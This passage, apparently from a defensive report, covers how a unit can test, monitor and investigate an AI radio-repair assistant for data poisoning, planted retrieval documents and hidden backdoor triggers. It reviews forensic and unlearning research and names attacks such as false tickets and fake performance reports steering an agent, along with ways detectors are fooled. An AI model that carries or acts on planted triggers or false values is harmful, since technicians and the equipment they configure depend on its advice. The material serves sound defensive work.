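None of these rates predicts how a large modern model would behave, because most of the models were small. In the smallest ones, the false statements made up about 35% of the training text, far more than an outsider could expect to place in a web crawl. The useful result for a tester is the mismatch between answers and decisions, which appeared in all eight models.

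### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the unit runs 300 trials and no planted error gets through. If the true failure rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of a clean run would be

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰.*

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The unit can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials *n* without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

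Even a rate of 1% may be too high, because it allows up to ten wrong settings a year if technicians ask for a critical setting 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes 300 separate situations. Asking ten questions 30 times each shows how much the model's answers to those questions vary, but provides little evidence about others. Similarly, 300 answers judged by five technicians mostly measure how those five people judge.

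Above all, the limit holds only for the kind of situation the testers sampled. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000. The chance that it turns up at least once in 300 random prompts is

*1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003,*

or about 0.3%. The testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it once, and they would still have to notice the bad answer. On a large system, such a trigger would come up all the time. If each of the half a million people who use GenAI.mil almost every day asked one question a day, about five questions a day would contain it.

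Random sampling is therefore a good way to estimate ordinary errors but is poorly suited to finding a hidden trigger. Testers have a better chance of finding one if they work through the conditions an attacker might choose. If the unit has 40 relay sites and six software versions, 240 questions cover every combination of site and version. That would expose a backdoor tied to one site, provided it reliably affects the answer and needs no further condition, such as an urgent tone. Testers can also try phrases flagged by backdoor scanners. The unit should report these trials separately, because the 1% calculation requires randomly sampled questions.

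### Testing against someone who knows the defences

A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail once an attacker studies it, as did the passage filter that Jung and colleagues tested on document stores. But adapting does not always help an attacker. When Graf and colleagues revised web comments to get past curation filters, the comments did not get through significantly more often.

The unit should therefore have some people attack the copy with full knowledge of its defences, including how the filters work. They should see whether each attempt succeeds and be free to revise their attacks. The report should give the number of attempts, the time allowed and the average result. It should also give the best result, because a real attacker would keep using whatever worked. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has an 87% chance of at least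 one success.

If a team fails to break the system, another team with more time or skill might still succeed. Even so, the team's failure is much better evidence that the system is secure than a high score against a published list of attacks, because the developers may have used that list to build the filter.

### What official texts require

No official text sets a pass mark for any of these tests. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy also pairs each type of attack with defences and assesses their limits. This makes it a good checklist for planning a test, but NIST describes it as voluntary guidance.

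The 2025 data-security guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners calls for new verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for holding that feedback to the same security standards as training data. It also recommends that customers ask suppliers for a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign such a certificate for a poisoned model if it hasn't found the poison, so the certificate cannot replace a test.

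Two parts of the guidance need care. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but in later fine-tuning experiments, large amounts of clean data sometimes barely weakened the poison. It also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign of drift, the slow movement of incoming data away from the training data. But a backdoor tied to one relay site would hardly change average performance.

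Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, is binding but applies only to "high-risk" systems. Providers must declare these systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the systems must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The article does not mention document stores or hidden instructions by name, though it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs. It leaves the methods of measurement to future benchmarks.

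These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the start at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the change. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the regulation, a system meant solely to assist users does not serve a safety function, so a repair assistant may not count as high-risk.

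The Act also excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), quoted by Verfassungsblog). Recital 24 justifies this partly by the special position of defence policy under the EU treaties and public international law. A European army's radio assistant would therefore fall outside Article 15, but a civilian operator of the same assistant could not rely on the exclusion.

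American defence law contains more specific duties, but leaves most of the detail to documents that the Pentagon must write. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days from 18 December 2025 to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must cover model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Data poisoning appears by name in the next section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, which orders a security framework for contractors. The Pentagon must write that framework into its procurement rules and weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development.

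A third section, 1533, creates a team to assess AI models across the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2027 as the deadline for the team's assessment framework, which must include testing procedures. Separate guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026).

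Officials also demand speed. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, sets these duties beside a January 2026 memorandum with a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", under which the department aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A programme that follows this schedule may have to repeat its tests several times a year, each time in less than a month. The Pentagon's test office, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for such work as still emerging. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), an October report by Congress's audit agency, found that the office responsible for AI across the department faces staffing and coordination problems in its work on responsible use.

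ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes the department's request for software that can run adversarial tests, tests of agents and tests with people involved, and keep monitoring a model's performance. Until such tools are in use, an approving officer will have to judge much of the evidence case by case.

### Evidence to demand before approval

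An approval should list the tasks it covers. Test results that justify using the assistant to find a page in a manual may not justify using it to change every radio on the network. If some of the evidence below is missing, the officer or manager can still approve uses where a wrong answer would do little harm and be easy to undo.

- A dated inventory of everything that can influence the answers, and proof that the tested version is the one people will use.
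- Results of the planted-error test, with separate counts for retrieval, repetition and action, next to false alarms and accuracy on ordinary questions.
- Results on realistic tasks as well as direct questions, compared with a clean version of the same model where one exists.
- The number of trials, how the testers chose them, the failure rate they can rule out, and the situations they did not test.
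- A report from people who attacked the system knowing its defences, including how many attempts they made and their best result.
- The supplier's written account of its data checks, and a promise to give notice before it changes the model.
- A list of changes that require a new test, and the name of the person who can suspend the assistant until that test is done.

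## Tracing and repairing corrupted advice

Suppose the assistant passed its tests and has been in service for six months. A technician asks about the restart fault, and the assistant recommends a timeout of 3 seconds. The printed card lists 30 seconds, so the technician reports the answer. Nobody knows yet where the 3-second figure came from, and a colleague who tries to help by deleting the suspicious ticket immediately could destroy the evidence.

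### Stopping the affected use

The person in charge should stop the suspect advice before looking for its cause. If only radio settings are in doubt, a filter can block every answer that contains one while technicians keep using the assistant to find pages in manuals. If the error may be in the model or its standing instructions, the whole assistant should go offline. In either case, the assistant should lose any permission to change equipment.

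The radios still need repair, so the unit needs a fallback procedure that does not depend on the assistant or its document store. This could be the printed card, a paper manual, the manufacturer's telephone number and a saved configuration for each site from before the bad advice. If a link is down, restoring that configuration is usually the safest first step. A second AI system that searches the same documents would be a poor substitute. Technicians should do a few repairs this way every few months, because people who joined after the assistant arrived may never have worked without it. Repairs will take longer, so someone also has to decide in advance which sites can wait.

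### What the logs must already contain

An investigator can examine only what the system recorded at the time. For every answer, the unit should keep:

- the question, the user, the time and the full answer
- the complete context, including standing instructions and saved notes
- the identifier, rank, version and hash of each retrieved passage
- the versions of the model and the search software, with their settings
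- every tool the assistant used and what it returned

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend keeping many of the same records. They also recommend logging who made each change to the assistant's memory and linking each answer to the notes the model had read. They argue that operators should plan for security failures as a normal part of running these systems. This is a position paper and does not measure how many attacks such logs would reveal.

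The assistant's account should not have permission to change the logs. If the unit uses a hosted model, it also needs the supplier to keep old versions available, or an investigator may test a different model from the one that gave the advice.

### Signs of manipulation

The same records can help detect corrupted advice before a technician notices anything. A script can run a fixed set of questions through the assistant every night and compare the recommended steps with the previous night's. If the restart procedure has specified 30 seconds for months and suddenly specifies 3, someone should find out which passage changed. A new document is worth checking if it quickly dominates answers about one fault. Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' searches.

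False performance data can corrupt advice even if nobody tampers with the model or the documents. Zhang and colleagues imagine a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An attacker sends it false reports that secure libraries have failed and that a malicious one has succeeded, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues would compare the events that programs sent with the events the central system received. They would also check whether one customer or access key accounts for, say, 90% of a tool's bad results, and whether anyone has changed the definition of success.

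A radio assistant that favours fixes with many successful tickets could go wrong in the same way. If someone used one login to close forty tickets as solved by a 3-second timeout, the radios' own records would show whether the links in those tickets had stayed up.

All these signs can have innocent causes. A new radio manual should be the main source for answers about that radio, and a software release can suddenly change a procedure. The person involved in most of the failures may be the one assigned the hardest repairs.

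### Reproducing the answer and removing its sources

The investigator should work on an isolated copy and begin by giving the same model the saved context twenty times, to see whether the 3-second answer is typical or a rare slip. The investigator then removes one input at a time and repeats the test. The results might look like these invented ones:

| What the model receives with the question | Answers recommending 3 seconds, out of 20 |
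|---|---|
| The full saved context | 19 |
| Everything except ticket A | 18 |
| Everything except ticket B | 19 |
| Everything except the saved notes | 19 |
| Everything except tickets A and B | 1 |
| Ticket A alone | 20 |
| Ticket B alone | 20 |
| No documents or notes | 0 |

Removing either ticket alone makes almost no difference, because the other still supplies the number. An investigator who stopped there would wrongly clear both. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in methods that remove one text at a time. Testing each passage alone and removing passages in pairs would expose the two tickets. Ten passages make 45 pairs, so testing each pair twenty times would take 900 runs.

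If the model still recommends 3 seconds without any documents or notes, the investigator should remove the standing instructions and then try an earlier version of the model.

### Tools that trace a wrong answer

Researchers have automated much of this search. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It ranks the document store by similarity to the question and gives the passages to the model in batches, five at a time in the main tests. It stops when half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then scores each passage it has tried on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It puts these scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the passages into two groups, with the higher-scoring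 group as its list of suspects.

Investigators need to look beyond the passages that the assistant retrieved. When the researchers limited RAGOrigin to those passages, it missed 48% of the texts planted by the standard PoisonedRAG attack. Deleting only the retrieved passages could also let other false ones be retrieved instead.

An older method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which passages caused the error. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it did badly against attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, because instructions in the planted texts misled the judging model too. These attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers deleted the texts RAGForensics identified. Attacks that planted a false answer succeeded at most 5% of the time after this clean-up, compared with 1% after RAGOrigin's. The older method is therefore much more useful against a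 false answer, such as a wrong timeout, than its overall results suggest.

AttnTrace examines the saved context instead of the whole store, so it can also trace a hidden instruction in a log. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. For each passage, it averages the weights of the few tokens with the highest weights. It repeats this on random subsets of the passages, so that two texts supporting the same error do not always compete for the model's attention. On one benchmark, 95% of the texts it flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method, scored 80% on both measures and took more than ten times as long.

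*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for poisoned documents before the assistant answers. TRACE measures which words in each retrieved document most strongly push the model towards beginning an answer. If the same influential words recur across several documents, and a second check finds the same pattern, it raises an alarm. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% with the same models and took about two to eight times as long. A more balanced setting caught 88% and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean searches.

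| Method | What it examines | Reported accuracy | Time per case | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The document store, after a reported error | 95% to 99% for false answers, 22% to 58% for forced refusals | Similar to RAGOrigin | The planted text does not mislead the judging model |
| RAGOrigin | The document store, after a reported error | 98% to 100% for false answers, 97% to 100% for forced refusals | About 2 seconds, at most $0.0004 | Users report errors honestly |
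| AttnTrace | The saved context, after a reported error | 95% of flagged texts malicious, 95% of malicious texts found | About 10 seconds | The defender has a model whose attention weights are visible |
| TRACE | The retrieved documents, before the answer | 88% of attacks caught, 13% false alarms | About 1 to 9 seconds | Several planted documents push the same answer |

The accuracy figures for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin come from two benchmarks with five planted texts per question, and the RAGOrigin times come from a machine with eight data-centre processors. A unit with one false ticket and a single local computer would probably get different results. TRACE suits the radio unit least. Chen and colleagues have not validated it against a single planted document, and its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean sets of documents that strongly supported the same correct answer. The unit's manuals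 and tickets should all give the timeout as 30 seconds, so TRACE might often flag good advice. Chen and colleagues recommend it only for initial screening.

### Attack, careless edit or old manual

These tools can find the passage that caused an error but cannot determine why it is there. RAGOrigin looks for a text that ranks highly and leads the model to the wrong answer, and an outdated manual can do both. It always divides the passages into two groups, so it will flag some as suspect even if nobody planted anything.

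Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model. This test identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. However, it would not distinguish a hallucination from a falsehood planted in training, because both would appear without documents.

The record contains the same login and the same wrong digit whether the 3 in ticket A is a typing slip, a value copied from an outdated manual or a deliberate change by someone using the technician's login.

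The investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the ticket. The technician may have handwritten notes, or remember which manual was open. Access records may show a login from an unusual place, or a series of small changes involving faults that matter only in an emergency. A careful saboteur would try to leave none of this evidence, and the investigator will sometimes have to report that the cause is unknown.

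The unit can act before it knows the cause. It can check everything else changed under that login, as it would if the edit were hostile, without accusing the login's owner. It should also be careful with user reports, because someone could report correct answers as false to get legitimate documents deleted. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a person verify such reports.

### Finding everyone who received the advice

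The unit should search the logs for the false ticket's identifier instead of the words "3 seconds". This will find every question for which the model received the ticket, however the model worded its answer. The unit can then check the radios' current settings to see where someone acted on the advice.

Suppose the ticket was in the context for 60 answers, 45 of them repeated its number, and 12 radios now use that number. The unit should correct those 12 radios first, including any that seem to work, because those may not have been through a busy period yet. It should then contact all 60 users, some of whom may have passed the advice on or written it down.

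### Deleting a bad document

Deleting the two false tickets takes seconds, but their content may survive in several other places:

- embeddings and saved search results
- notes in the assistant's memory
- later tickets that record 3 seconds as the fix
- copies that staff have uploaded to other assistants
- backups and future fine-tuning data

The logs and the store's version history can help find most of these. The unit should also keep a list of withdrawn documents and check every import against it, because a backup restored later could bring the tickets back. After the clean-up, the investigator should ask the original question again, in several wordings, and check which passages the search now returns, since a third false ticket may have ranked just below the first two.

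### Replacing or repairing a poisoned model

If the false value is in the model itself, there is no single file to delete. The quickest repair is to return to a version from before the poisoning or switch to a model with a separate training history. If the unit's own fine-tuning caused the problem, the unit can correct the tickets and repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy of the original model. Poison from pretraining is much harder to remove, because only the developer could repeat that training, at great expense.

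Retraining also fails if some of the poison remains in the data because, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, any unidentified examples will reintroduce the trigger. Tracing a bad answer back to those examples is difficult. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, started from one poisoned test example and found that even the most advanced versions of a standard method were unreliable.

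Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favorable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. None removed every type of poison from the two models tested, a small image classifier and GPT-2.

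One of the eight methods was further training on the clean data. It worked fairly well against poison meant to make a model worse at everything, raising the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. But it typically failed against attacks on particular targets, even when general accuracy was good. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison shifts a model's parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. So for the radio unit, a good average score after further fine-tuning is no evidence that the false timeout is gone. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied with the attack. One method could no longer preserve an image classifier's ordinary accuracy when the poisoned examples doubled from 2,500 to 5,000.

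Some unlearning methods can replace one wrong answer with another. Gradient ascent, a common technique, trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely. In a task with a fixed set of answers, the probabilities must add up to 1, so other answers become more likely. If the model were choosing a timeout, for example, a trigger that used to produce a timeout of 3 might now produce another wrong value.

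Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, try to avoid this by training the model to respond the same way with or without the suspected trigger. They tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all on text classification. They compared each repaired model's accuracy on texts containing the trigger with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer than the best rival in 30 of the 45 cases.

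The absolute results are less encouraging for larger models. The repaired model came within one percentage point of the retrained one in 12 of 18 tests on two small models, but in only 8 of 27 tests on three models of about seven billion parameters. In the worst case, a news-sorting task where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the repaired model got 46.8% right, compared with 78.5% for the retrained one. The method also has to estimate the trigger from suspicious training examples, so it may miss one that nobody has noticed.

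None of these studies removed a false technical value from a model that writes repair procedures. For now, the radio unit should replace the model if it can and treat unlearning as experimental. After any repair, it should repeat its tests on realistic tasks, because corrective training can fix a fact without fixing the decisions that depend on it. The unit can then return the assistant to service one task at a time, starting with tasks where a wrong answer is easy to undo.
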